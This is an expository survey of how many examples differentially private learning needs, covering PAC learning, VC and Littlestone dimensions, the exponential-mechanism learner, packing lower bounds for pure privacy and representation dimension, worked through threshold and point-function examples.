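# How many examples does private learning need? VC dimension, privacy and the generic constructions

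## Background: PAC learning, VC dimension and differential privacy

Private learning, a branch of learning theory, studies algorithms that learn a general rule from records about people while revealing very little about any one person. Learning theory, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in the 1980s, studies how many examples an algorithm needs before its predictions on new cases are reliable. Differential privacy, defined in 2006, limits how much the output of a computation can depend on a single record. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues combined the two in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2013; first version 2008).

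In their medical example, each record holds a person's gender, age and blood pressure history, and whether that person has had a heart attack. The algorithm must predict heart attacks from the other details while keeping the whole record confidential, not only the diagnosis.

### Learning from random examples

The domain X is the set of possible inputs. A concept is a function that gives every point of X a label, 0 or 1, and a concept class C is a set of concepts. An unknown probability distribution over X produces the points, and an unknown target concept c from C labels them. The learner receives n independent labelled examples (x, c(x)) and outputs a hypothesis h, also a function from X to {0, 1}. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a new point x from the same distribution.

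Valiant's criterion for successful learning is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A learner is an (α, β)-PAC learner for C if, for every distribution on X and every target in C, its hypothesis has error at most α with probability at least 1 − β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of producing a hypothesis that mislabels at most 10% of new points. The learner knows the class C but not the distribution, which is why the guarantee has to cover every distribution. Papers on learning without privacy usually write ε and δ instead of α and β, but private learning uses ε and δ for the privacy parameters.

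The sample complexity of C is the smallest n for which such a learner exists. The definition places no limit on running time, so a learner may check every concept in a very large class one by one, as many constructions in this subject do.

So far we have assumed that some concept in C labels all the data correctly, which is called the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the distribution is over pairs (x, y) of a point and a label, and the labels may be noisy or follow a rule outside C. Zero error may then be impossible, so the learner only has to output, with probability at least 1 − β, a hypothesis with error at most OPT + α, where OPT is the smallest error of any concept in C.

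A proper learner always outputs a member of C, while an improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote among several concepts.

### The VC dimension

A class C shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some concept in C produces that labelling. The VC dimension of C, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that C shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. For example, the functions on a line that are 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it shatter any two points. They cannot shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Shattering d points takes 2^d different concepts, so the VC dimension never exceeds log2 |C|. It can be far smaller, and it can be finite when C is infinite.

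Its usefulness comes from a counting fact, the Sauer–Shelah bound. On m points there are 2^m conceivable labellings. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d

of them when m ≥ d ≥ 1, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The growth is polynomial in m rather than exponential. For intervals and 100 points the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, and intervals do produce exactly that many labellings, out of roughly 10^30 conceivable ones.

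In the realizable setting, a learner for a finite class C can output any concept that agrees with its whole sample. A concept with error above α agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − α)^n, which is at most e^(−αn). By a union bound, the probability that any such concept in C agrees with the whole sample is at most |C| · e^(−αn). This is at most β when n ≥ (ln |C| + ln(1/β))/α, so that many examples are enough.

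For an infinite class, that calculation gives no bound. The standard approach is to imagine a second sample of the same size. A concept that fits the first sample but has a large error would very probably make many mistakes on the second, so only the ways the concepts label these 2n points matter, and the Sauer–Shelah bound limits how many there are. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) uses a version in which (8/α)(d ln(16/α) + ln(2/β)) examples are enough for every learner that outputs a consistent concept. This bound does not depend directly on the size of the domain or the class.

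### How many examples learning needs without privacy

In the other direction, no learner can succeed with far fewer than d/α examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) collects the classic lower bounds, which are (d − 1)/(32α) for α up to 1/8 and β up to 1/100, and ((1 − α)/α) · ln(1/β). The first bound depends on d because a distribution can put almost all its probability on one of d shattered points and spread a total of 8α evenly over the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32α) examples then contains on average at most a quarter of these rare points. Every labelling of the rest is still possible, so against a random target the learner can only guess their labels, and its expected error is at least 8α · 3/4 · 1/2 = 3α.

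This lower bound and the guarantee for consistent learners differ by a factor of log(1/α), which no one removed until 2015. Hanneke did so with a majority vote of many consistent classifiers, each trained on a different but heavily overlapping part of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, showed that three classifiers are enough. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a consistent concept to each, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the three concepts are wrong there, and they proved that two independently trained concepts rarely err at the same point. Rawal first had a longer proof, and runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro helped the pair find the short recursive proof they published.

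A vote of three concepts need not be a concept in C, so this learner is improper. For some classes every proper learner pays the extra log(1/α), as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall in their survey of the history. With d for the VC dimension, the baselines are, up to constant factors:

- (d + log(1/β))/α in the realizable setting;
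- (d + log(1/β))/α² in the agnostic setting.

The square arises because telling apart two concepts with similar error rates is like detecting a slightly biased coin. If the best concept errs on 49% of points and another errs on 50%, the bias to detect is one percentage point, which takes on the order of 10,000 tosses rather than 100. In the agnostic setting, the learner that simply outputs the concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample attains the optimal order of sample complexity.

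Thus a class is learnable in either setting exactly when its VC dimension is finite. No other feature of the class changes the sample complexity by more than a constant factor, except that proper learners may need an extra logarithmic factor.

### Differential privacy

Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same length and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set F of possible outputs,

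Pr[A(S) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ F] + δ.

The probability is over the algorithm's coin tosses. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0 and approximate differential privacy when δ is small but positive. For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.1 one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by at most about 10%, ignoring δ.

A survey technique due to Stanley Warner illustrates the definition. Each respondent answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. Either response is at most twice as likely under one true answer as under the other, so the method is pure differentially private with ε = ln 2, about 0.69. Analysts can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes" because they know the rate of false answers.

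A private learner for C is an algorithm that is both an (α, β)-PAC learner for C and (ε, δ)-differentially private. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues stress that accuracy has to hold only for typical samples, which come from one distribution and, in the realizable setting, are labelled by one concept, while privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that no concept in C fits. Privacy cannot depend on an assumption about the distribution, because an attacker may know things about the participants that invalidate it.

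Four general facts about differential privacy do most of the work in later constructions.

Post-processing preserves privacy. If A is (ε, δ)-private, then so is any computation on its output that does not use the data again.

Privacy losses add up under composition. Running an (ε1, δ1)-private algorithm and an (ε2, δ2)-private algorithm on the same data, and releasing both results, is (ε1 + ε2, δ1 + δ2)-private. For k algorithms with the same parameters this gives (kε, kδ), even if the choice of each algorithm depends on earlier results. Approximate privacy allows a smaller bound on the total ε when k is large. For any δ′ in (0, 1], the combination is (ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + 2kε², kδ + δ′)-private. A hundred runs at ε = 0.01 then have a total ε of about 0.55 instead of 1, if one accepts an additional δ′ of one in a million. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification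 by Subsampling*, shows by example that simple addition is the best possible rule for pure privacy.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to datasets that differ in k records, with parameters kε and δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). Many impossibility proofs use this fact, because it implies that an algorithm with few records can hardly react to its data. Some papers, including *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026), call two datasets neighbours when one arises from the other by adding or deleting a record. Replacing a record is one deletion and one addition, so group privacy with k = 2 translates between the conventions, and sample complexities change only by constant factors.

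The fourth fact is amplification by subsampling. If an (ε, δ)-private algorithm runs on m records chosen at random from n, and the choice is kept secret, the result is private with respect to the full dataset with parameters ln(1 + (m/n)(e^ε − 1)) and (m/n)δ. At ε = 1, using a random tenth of the data reduces ε to about 0.16. The algorithm run on the subsample must itself be private. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues warn that running an ordinary learner on a random subset is not private in general.

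That failed idea also explains how small δ has to be. Consider an algorithm that publishes one of its n records, chosen at random. Changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1/n, so the algorithm is (0, 1/n)-private, even though every run completely exposes one person's record. The same trick would make private learning trivial. If an ordinary learner needs 50 examples, we could collect 5,000 and run it on a random 50 of them. The result would be (0, 0.01)-private, but the 50 people chosen would have no protection. In general the trick needs n = m/δ examples to run a learner that needs m, so requiring δ < 1/n rules it out for every m ≥ 1. The usual requirement is that δ be well below 1/n. Steinke suggests at most one in a million, and Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) use δ = 1/n^1.1 for a recent lower bound in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*.

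### Thresholds, the running example

Threshold functions are the simplest class that shows how many more examples private learning needs. Let the domain be the integers 1 to T. For each t from 0 to T, the threshold function at t labels every x ≤ t with 1 and every x > t with 0, so the class has T + 1 functions.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single point x can receive either label, since the threshold t = x labels it 1 and t = x − 1 labels it 0. But for two points x < y, no threshold labels x with 0 and y with 1. The Sauer–Shelah bound is also exact here, since m points have 1 + m labellings, one for each place where the 1s can stop.

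Without privacy, a learner can output any threshold that fits the sample, meaning one between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Its error exceeds α only if the sample has no example in the interval of probability α just below the true threshold, or none in the interval of probability α just above it. Each of these events has probability at most e^(−αn), so ln(2/β)/α examples are enough. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is 37 examples, whatever the value of T.

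A different measure of the class, the Littlestone dimension, does grow with T. It comes from online learning in the realizable setting, where an adversary chooses points one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. Some concept in C must fit all the labels the adversary reveals, and the learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. A mistake tree describes the adversary's strategy. It is a complete binary tree in which each inner node holds a point of the domain and has two outgoing edges, labelled 0 and 1. The class realises the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some concept in C gives each point on the path the label of the edge the path takes. The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, is the depth of the deepest tree the class realises.

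The adversary starts at the root of the tree. At each node, it presents the point there, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and moves down the edge with the opposite label. A tree of depth k therefore forces any deterministic learner to make k mistakes. A learner can also limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension. For each new point, it divides the concepts consistent with the labels so far into those that label the point 0 and those that label it 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Whenever that prediction is wrong, the remaining concepts have a strictly smaller Littlestone dimension.

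For thresholds the tree is a binary search. With T = 7, the root is the point 4. If its label is 1, the threshold is at least 4 and the next point is 6. If its label is 0, the threshold is at most 3 and the next point is 2. The points 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the last level, which gives a tree of depth 3 whose eight paths correspond to the eight thresholds from 0 to 7. No deeper tree is possible, because each path requires a different concept and there are only eight. For general T the Littlestone dimension is log2(T + 1), rounded down.

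The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, since a shattered set of d points gives a shattered tree of depth d, with one point used at all the nodes of each level. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Thresholds over the whole numbers have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because they realise trees of every depth. This matters for privacy because a class can be learned under approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, a theorem from 2018 to 2020 that Moran and Yan include in their survey of earlier results.

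The iterated logarithm, log* T, appears often in this subject. It is the number of times one must apply log2 to T to reach a value of at most 1. For T = 65,536, the successive values are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* T = 4.

| Domain size T | VC dimension of thresholds | Littlestone dimension | log* T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2^64 | 1 | 64 | 5 |
| 2^65,536 | 1 | 65,536 | 5 |

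### How a consistent learner leaks

Suppose six people take a hearing test. Each point is a person's age, from 1 to 100, and its label is 1 if the person can hear a certain high tone. The people aged 12, 25 and 41 hear it, and those aged 58, 73 and 90 do not. A common way to choose a consistent threshold is to output the largest point with label 1. Here the learner publishes the threshold 41, which is the exact age of one participant.

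If a 30-year-old who also hears the tone replaces the 41-year-old, the output changes from 41 to 30. The event "the output is 41" has probability 1 on the old dataset and 0 on the new one, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every ε and every δ below 1. Outputting the midpoint between 41 and 58 instead hides little. Rounded down, it is 49, and anyone who knows the other five records can work out that the remaining person is 40 or 41.

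Choosing at random among the consistent thresholds does not rescue the approach either. Keep the people aged 12, 25, 73 and 90, and vary the two in the middle:

- a 41-year-old who hears the tone and a 42-year-old who does not: only the threshold 41 fits;
- a 41-year-old who hears it and a 43-year-old who does not: 41 and 42 both fit;
- a 42-year-old who hears it and a 43-year-old who does not: only 42 fits.

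The middle dataset is a neighbour of both others. A consistent learner never outputs 42 on the dataset above, so it can output 42 on the middle dataset with probability at most δ. Likewise, it never outputs 41 on the dataset below, so it can output 41 on the middle dataset with probability at most δ. It must output one of the two on the middle dataset, so δ must be at least 1/2. This bound applies to any learner that always fits its sample perfectly.

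Support vector machines, an example given by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, have the same problem as threshold learners, because a handful of training points determine the separating plane they output. A private learner has to be random, and it must sometimes choose a hypothesis that contradicts a few of its own examples. The first general private learner, from 2008, chooses at random and gives hypotheses with fewer mistakes a higher probability.

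A private learner therefore needs enough data that a few contradictions do not matter. It is also a learner, so the lower bound of order d/α still applies. Thresholds on 2^64 points have VC dimension 1, but the table lists two larger numbers that might matter under privacy, 5 and 64. How many more examples does privacy require, and which property of the class determines that number?

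## 2008: the first private learner that works for every finite class

A learner can privately measure the quality of one concept by adding a little random noise to its number of mistakes on the sample, because changing one record changes that number by at most 1. Finding a good concept is harder, because there may be billions to compare. If the learner published a noisy count for every concept, composition would divide the total ε among |C| counts, and the sample would have to grow roughly in proportion to |C| to outweigh the noise. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues avoided this by releasing only the selected concept, which they chose with the exponential mechanism. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced that mechanism a year earlier for designing auctions.

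### The exponential mechanism

The mechanism needs a finite set of candidate outputs that does not depend on the data, and a score for each candidate on each dataset. Here the candidates are the concepts in C, and the score is minus the number of training mistakes. Write m(S, h) for the number of examples in the sample S that h labels wrongly. The learner gives each concept h the weight e^(−ε·m(S, h)/2) and outputs h with probability

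Pr[output = h] = e^(−ε·m(S, h)/2) / (sum of the weights of all concepts in C).

Each further mistake multiplies the weight by e^(−ε/2), which is about 0.78 at ε = 0.5.

The hearing test with six people has 101 possible thresholds, from 0 to 100. Of these, 17 fit the sample perfectly, 31 make one mistake, 30 make two and 23 make three. At ε = 0.5 the learner outputs a perfect threshold with probability 24%, not much better than the 17% from picking at random. If 100 people of each age had taken the test, with the same results, every imperfect threshold would make at least 100 mistakes and have a weight of at most e^(−25). The learner would then almost always output one of the perfect thresholds, which run from 41 to 57.

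To prove privacy, let S and S′ be neighbours. For every concept h, m(S, h) and m(S′, h) differ by at most 1, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. The probability of each output is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Adding up over the outputs in any set F gives pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

To bound the error, let k be the smallest number of mistakes that any concept makes on S. The sum of the weights is then at least e^(−εk/2). A concept with k + t or more mistakes has a weight of at most e^(−ε(k+t)/2), so the learner outputs it with probability at most e^(−εt/2). Since there are at most |C| such concepts, the probability that the output makes t or more mistakes beyond the minimum is at most |C|·e^(−εt/2), which equals β when t = (2/ε)·ln(|C|/β). The size of the class enters only through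 its logarithm because the weights fall exponentially with the number of mistakes.

### From training mistakes to errors on new examples

A learner must also do well on new points, so the training mistakes have to reflect the true error. In the agnostic setting, a standard concentration inequality (Hoeffding's) implies that the training error of one concept differs from its true error by α/3 or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nα²/9). A union bound over C multiplies this by |C|. If no concept has such a deviation, the best concept has training error below OPT + α/3. The exponential mechanism then outputs a concept with training error of OPT + 2α/3 or more with probability at most |C|·e^(−εαn/6). In every other case, the true error of the output is below OPT + α. The total probability of failure is at most

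|C| · (2e^(−2nα²/9) + e^(−εαn/6)).

Each of the two terms is at most β/2 if n is at least 4.5·ln(4|C|/β)/α² and at least 6·ln(2|C|/β)/(αε). This gives the bound of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, which is of order

(ln |C| + ln(1/β)) · max(1/(αε), 1/α²).

Without privacy, the same union-bound argument requires (ln |C| + ln(1/β))/α² examples, up to a constant. Privacy therefore does not change the order of this bound when ε is at least α. For smaller ε, it multiplies the bound by α/ε.

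In the realizable setting the 1/α² term disappears. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues note this in a remark, and one short calculation proves it. The target makes no mistakes, so its weight is 1 and the sum of the weights is at least 1. The learner therefore outputs a given concept h with probability at most the weight of h. If h has true error p > α, each random example leaves that weight unchanged with probability 1 − p and multiplies it by e^(−ε/2) with probability p. Averaged over random samples, the weight is (1 − p(1 − e^(−ε/2)))^n, which is at most e^(−αn(1 − e^(−ε/2))). With at most |C| such concepts, the probability of failure is at most β when

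n ≥ (ln |C| + ln(1/β)) / (α(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

The numerator and the α are the same as in the non-private bound for a finite class. The new factor in the denominator, 1 − e^(−ε/2), approaches 1 as ε grows. When ε is small, it is close to ε/2, so privacy multiplies the bound by about 2/ε.

### How far the construction reaches

The exponential mechanism can also choose among hypotheses outside C. Suppose some learner, private or not, learns C and always describes its hypothesis in at most L bits. Fewer than 2^(L+1) hypotheses have such a description, and for every target and distribution at least one of them is good. Running the exponential mechanism over all these hypotheses therefore gives a private learner for C, and the number of examples it needs grows linearly with L. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues concluded that every class that is learnable from polynomially many examples, with outputs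 of polynomial length, is also privately learnable from polynomially many examples. Before that, it was unclear how much privacy would raise the sample complexity, even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

They also sketch a variant for classes without a fixed limit on description length. It works in rounds, each using twice as many examples as the last and searching only hypotheses with sufficiently short descriptions. The number of examples is random, and its average is similar to what a non-private learner that compresses its data would need.

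The theorem does not bound the running time, and the obvious implementation computes a weight for every concept in C. In general, the learner is not an algorithm. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give the example of a class indexed by the elements of the halting problem, the set of programs that eventually stop. No computer can decide membership in that set for every program. If a computer can recognise the concepts and the points of the domain, and their descriptions have a known maximum length, it can run the learner in finite expected time.

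### From log |C| to the VC dimension

On a finite domain X, a concept is simply a labelling of all the points of X. The Sauer–Shelah bound, applied to the whole domain at once, therefore limits the size of the class. If C has VC dimension d ≥ 1, then

|C| ≤ (e|X|/d)^d, so ln |C| ≤ d · ln(e|X|/d).

Substituting this into the agnostic bound gives a private learner that needs on the order of

(d · ln |X| + ln(1/β)) · max(1/(αε), 1/α²)

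examples. Unlike the non-private bounds, this one contains the size of the domain, and the domain multiplies the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on ten features of 16 bits each, the VC dimension is 11 and log2 |X| is 160. The resulting limit on log2 |C| is about 1,740.

### The original route: private synthetic data

The 2008 conference paper by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues took its VC bound from a result on publishing data and did not contain this counting argument. That result came from *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* by Blum, Ligett and Roth (2008), who had seen an early version of the generic learner and applied the exponential mechanism to whole datasets instead of single concepts.

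The goal is a synthetic dataset, a list of artificial records that can replace the real ones for certain analyses. For every concept c in a class C, the share of records with c(x) = 1 should differ by at most α between the synthetic and the real data. Analysts can then ask as many questions about concepts in C as they like, because post-processing causes no further privacy loss.

The construction works because every dataset, however large, has a small substitute. If k is of order d·log(1/α)/α², a random sample of k records from the real data has a positive probability of giving shares within α/2 of the true values for all concepts in C at once, so at least one dataset of k records is a good substitute. The list of all datasets of k records from X therefore contains a good substitute for every possible input. This list has |X|^k entries and can supply the candidates because it does not depend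 on the real data.

The score of a candidate is minus its gap, meaning the largest difference, over all concepts in C, between its share and the real share. One changed record moves a real share by at most 1/n, so the mechanism can use the weight e^(−εn·gap/2) and remain ε-private. The good substitute has a weight of at least e^(−εαn/4). Each candidate with a gap of α or more has a weight of at most e^(−εαn/2), and there are at most |X|^k of them. The probability of a bad output is at most |X|^k · e^(−εαn/4), which is at most β when

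n ≥ (4/(αε)) · (k · ln |X| + ln(1/β)).

With the value of k from above, this is of order d·log |X|·log(1/α)/(α³ε) + log(1/β)/(αε).

A learner can use this by treating each labelled example (x, y) as one record. The questions are then, for every c in C, what share of the records c mislabels, and they have the same VC dimension as C. The learner publishes synthetic examples and outputs the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

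At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the factor 1/(α³ε) is 2,000, while max(1/(αε), 1/α²) is 100. The first is larger because a synthetic dataset has to be accurate for every concept in the class at once, whereas a learner needs only one good concept. An anonymous reviewer pointed out the shorter Sauer–Shelah proof, and Kasiviswanathan and colleagues adopted it in their full version.

Private synthetic data remained a separate problem, and there the size of the domain does matter under pure privacy. Blum and colleagues proved that no purely private mechanism can publish accurate data for intervals on a continuous line. Such data would reveal an approximate median. If all n records are 0, the mechanism can output only countably many medians with positive probability, so some value v has probability zero. Now change the records from 0 to v one at a time. Under pure privacy, each change multiplies a probability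 by at most e^ε, so v still has probability zero when every record is v, even though v is then the only acceptable answer.

### Thresholds on 2^32 points

Take a domain of 2^32 points, such as all numbers that fit in 32 bits, with α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5. The class has 2^32 + 1 thresholds, so ln |C| is 22.2, and ln(1/β) is 3.0. The factor 1 − e^(−0.25) is 0.221. The realizable bound gives

n ≥ 25.18 / (0.1 · 0.221), which is 1,139 examples.

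Without privacy, 37 examples are enough. About 1,000 of the 1,139 examples in the private bound come from the ln |C| term. Each doubling of the domain adds 31 examples to the private bound and none to the non-private one, so on 2^64 points the bounds are 2,141 and 37.

In the agnostic setting, the explicit constants above give 11,954 examples. The sampling-error term determines this number, since the privacy term alone would require only 3,105.

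The large number in the realizable case is not just a product of loose analysis, because the exponential mechanism over the thresholds can fail even with 500 examples. Suppose the true threshold is a point t in the middle of the domain, and the distribution puts slightly more than 10% of its probability on t, the same on t + 1, and the rest on the two end points. Every other threshold mislabels t or t + 1 and so misses the accuracy target. With 500 examples, a typical wrong threshold makes about 50 mistakes and has a weight of e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. But there are 2^32 wrong thresholds, with a total weight of about 16,000 against a weight of 1 for t, so the mechanism almost always picks a wrong one. A different private learner might succeed on this distribution.

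### Is log |C| or the VC dimension the right measure?

Non-private learning theory also began with a log |C| bound for finite classes, which was later replaced by one based on the VC dimension. The VC argument works because only the labellings of the sample matter, and there are few of them. A private learner could try to use this by keeping one concept for each labelling. In the hearing test, the thresholds 0, 12, 25, 41, 58, 73 and 90 produce all seven labellings of the six ages, so the learner would have seven candidates instead of 101. At ε = 0.5 it would output 41 with probability 21%. If a 30-year-old replaced the 41-year-old, 41 would no longer be a candidate, so its probability would be zero. The learner would therefore satisfy the privacy definition only with δ of at least 0.21. The privacy proof requires the same list of candidates for neighbouring datasets, but this list changes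 with the sample.

This shows that one shortcut fails, but it does not prove that the number of examples must grow with log |C| for every private learner. In 2008, Blum and colleagues wrote that their theorem settled whether private learning has a bound based on the VC dimension. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues pointed out that the theorem still requires a finite domain, just as their own bound requires a finite class, while the classic bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis requires neither. Neither paper proved a lower bound for private learning, so the only known lower bound was the non-private one, of order d/α. For thresholds on 2^32 points, the number of examples needed could have been anywhere from a few dozen to about a thousand.

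Lower bounds for pure privacy began to appear in 2010. For approximate privacy, Beimel and colleagues reported in 2014 that they knew of no lower bound, and of no generic construction that needed fewer examples than the 2008 learner.

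## 2010 to 2014: pure privacy costs more than the VC dimension

The first lower bound for private learning was for point functions. A point function on the domain {1, …, T} is 1 at a single point j and 0 elsewhere, and the class contains one for each j. Its VC dimension is 1, because no point function gives two points the label 1. Without privacy, a learner can output any point function that fits the sample, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on T. The 2008 learner needs a number that grows with log T. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity for Private Learning and Private Data Release* (Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim, 2010) proved that under pure privacy no proper learner can avoid this growth, but an improper learner can.

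### The packing argument

Suppose a proper, purely ε-private learner for point functions uses n examples. For each j, let S_j be the dataset of n copies of the example (j, 1). The learner receives S_j if the distribution puts all its probability on j and the target is the point function at j. Every other point function then has error 1, so on S_j the learner must output the function at j with probability at least 1 − β.

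Now run the learner on S_1. The datasets S_1 and S_j differ in n records, so by group privacy the learner outputs the function at j with probability at least (1 − β)e^(−εn). This holds for all T − 1 values of j other than 1, and each of these outputs is wrong for S_1. Their total probability is therefore at most β, which gives (T − 1)(1 − β)e^(−εn) ≤ β, or

n ≥ (ln(T − 1) + ln((1 − β)/β))/ε.

This is called a packing argument. Each of the many datasets needs its own set of acceptable outputs, and these sets do not overlap. Pure privacy forces the learner to give every set some probability on every dataset, and on any one dataset these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

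*Bounds on the sample complexity for private learning and private data release* (Beimel, Brenner and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the 2010 paper, adds the missing factor 1/α. The distribution now puts slightly more than α on j and the rest on the point 1. A typical sample contains at most 2αn copies of j, so two such samples differ in at most 4αn records instead of n. The lower bound becomes order (log T + log(1/β))/(αε), matching the 2008 learner. With 2^32 points, α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, a proper learner needs about 120 examples, and 1,139 are enough.

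A similar argument works for thresholds. If a distribution puts half its probability on t and half on t + 1, only the threshold at t has error below 1/2, so proper learners for thresholds also need on the order of log T examples.

The packing argument also applies to private synthetic data. Suppose every record in a dataset holds the point 1, except for a share 3α of records that hold the point j. No single release can be accurate to within α for two different values of j, so any purely private release that preserves the share of records at every point to within α needs on the order of log T/(αε) records, whatever the format of its output. The log |X| in the 2008 bound of Blum and colleagues is therefore unavoidable in general.

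### An improper learner with a constant number of examples

The packing argument for learners depends on the fact that no point function is accurate for two different datasets S_j. An improper learner can output a function that is accurate for many targets at once. The learner of Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim works as follows:

1. With probability α/8, stop and output a failure symbol.
2. Keep each example with probability α/4 and discard the rest.
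3. If no point function fits the remaining examples, output the failure symbol. If one of them has label 1, start from the point function at that point. Otherwise, start from the function that is 0 everywhere.
4. At every point of the domain, flip the value of the starting function independently with probability α/8, and output the result.

This learner is purely private with ε = ln 4, and discarding more examples lowers ε further. Suppose two datasets differ in one record. Usually the learner discards that record, in which case its output has the same distribution on both datasets. If it keeps the record, the starting function can change at only one point, and because of the random flips the output takes either value there with probability at least α/8. Keeping the record can therefore raise the probability of a given hypothesis by a factor of at most 8/α. Since the learner keeps it with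 probability only α/4, the overall factor is below 4. A kept record can also conflict with the others, but step 1 covers that case by giving the failure symbol a positive probability on every dataset.

The flips add an expected error of only α/8 under any distribution. A single run can still fail with probability up to 3/4, so the full learner repeats the procedure on separate data and uses the exponential mechanism to pick one of the resulting hypotheses.

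The number of examples does not depend on T, but with the constants in the 2013 proof, α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5 require about 140 million. The result shows that privacy does not require the number of examples for this class to grow with log T. It also shows that under pure privacy, restricting to proper learners can raise the sample complexity without limit, whereas without privacy the restriction raises it by at most a logarithmic factor in 1/α. Approximate privacy differs here too, with a constant bound for points that *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (2025) traces to a 2013 result.

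This learner's output is 1 on about Tα/8 points, although the target is 1 on only one. Beimel, Brenner and colleagues proved that a learner with so few examples must do something similar. If a purely private learner usually outputs functions that are 1 on at most z points, one can run it a few times, list all the points on which its outputs are 1, and then use fresh examples and the exponential mechanism to choose a point function from this list. The last step takes order log z examples.

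The list contains a good choice whenever some output h is accurate. If h is 1 at the target point t, then t is on the list. If h is 0 at t, any point j where h is 1 will do, because the point function at j errs only on t and j, and h errs on both. A few spare points cover the case where h is 0 everywhere. The result is a proper private learner, so the packing bound applies to it. Outputs that are 1 on only a few points would give a short list of candidates for the target, so a learner that needs far fewer than log T examples must output functions that are 1 on at least T^c points, for some constant c > 0.

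### The representation dimension

Running the exponential mechanism over a list shorter than the class itself can save examples. The list must contain, for every target and distribution, a hypothesis with error at most α. For point functions, a list of order log T/α² functions is enough, and the number of examples then grows only with log log T, which is still worse than the constant bound.

No fixed list can do much better. A list of fewer than log2 T functions can label a point in fewer than T ways, so two points j and j′ get the same label from every function on the list. If the distribution puts probability 1/2 on each and the target is the point function at j, every function on the list has error 1/2.

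*Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer 2014, first presented in 2013) replaced the fixed list of hypotheses with a random one. The learner draws a set of hypotheses before it looks at the data. For every target and distribution, the set must contain an accurate hypothesis with high probability, but no single set has to work for all targets and distributions.

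For point functions, the construction draws M = (4/α) ln(1/β) functions, each of which is 1 at each point independently with probability α/2. For any target point j, a given function is 1 at j with probability α/2. If it is, its only errors are the other points where it is 1, so its expected error is at most α/2, and with probability at least 1/2 its error is at most α. Each function therefore has error at most α with probability at least α/4, and the chance that all M fail is at most (1 − α/4)^M, which is at most β. The number M does not depend on T.

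A probabilistic representation of a class C is a probability distribution over finite hypothesis sets. For every target in C and every distribution on X, a set drawn from the representation must, with probability at least 3/4, contain a hypothesis with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of C, RepDim(C), is the smallest value of ln |H| over all such representations, where H is the largest set that the representation can produce. For points, it is at most ln 23, about 3.1, for every T.

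The learner draws a hypothesis set H from the representation and runs the exponential mechanism on H. The draw does not use the data, so the learner has the same pure privacy guarantee as the exponential mechanism. It needs on the order of (ln |H| + ln(1/β))/(αε) examples. For point functions with α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the conditions in the proof are satisfied by 2,722 examples. By a similar calculation, the 2008 learner needs fewer examples on domains of up to about 2^82 points.

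A learner with small α also needs sets that contain hypotheses with error below 1/4. To get them, it draws order log(1/α) sets and forms every majority vote that takes one hypothesis from each set. The proof that one of these votes is accurate uses an argument from boosting, a method that combines weak predictors. The argument takes a good hypothesis from the first set, gives more weight to the points it mislabels, takes a hypothesis from the second set that is good for the new weights, and so on. The learner never carries out these steps, which only prove that a good vote exists. The number of votes is the product of the set sizes, so ln |H| grows by a factor of order log(1/α).

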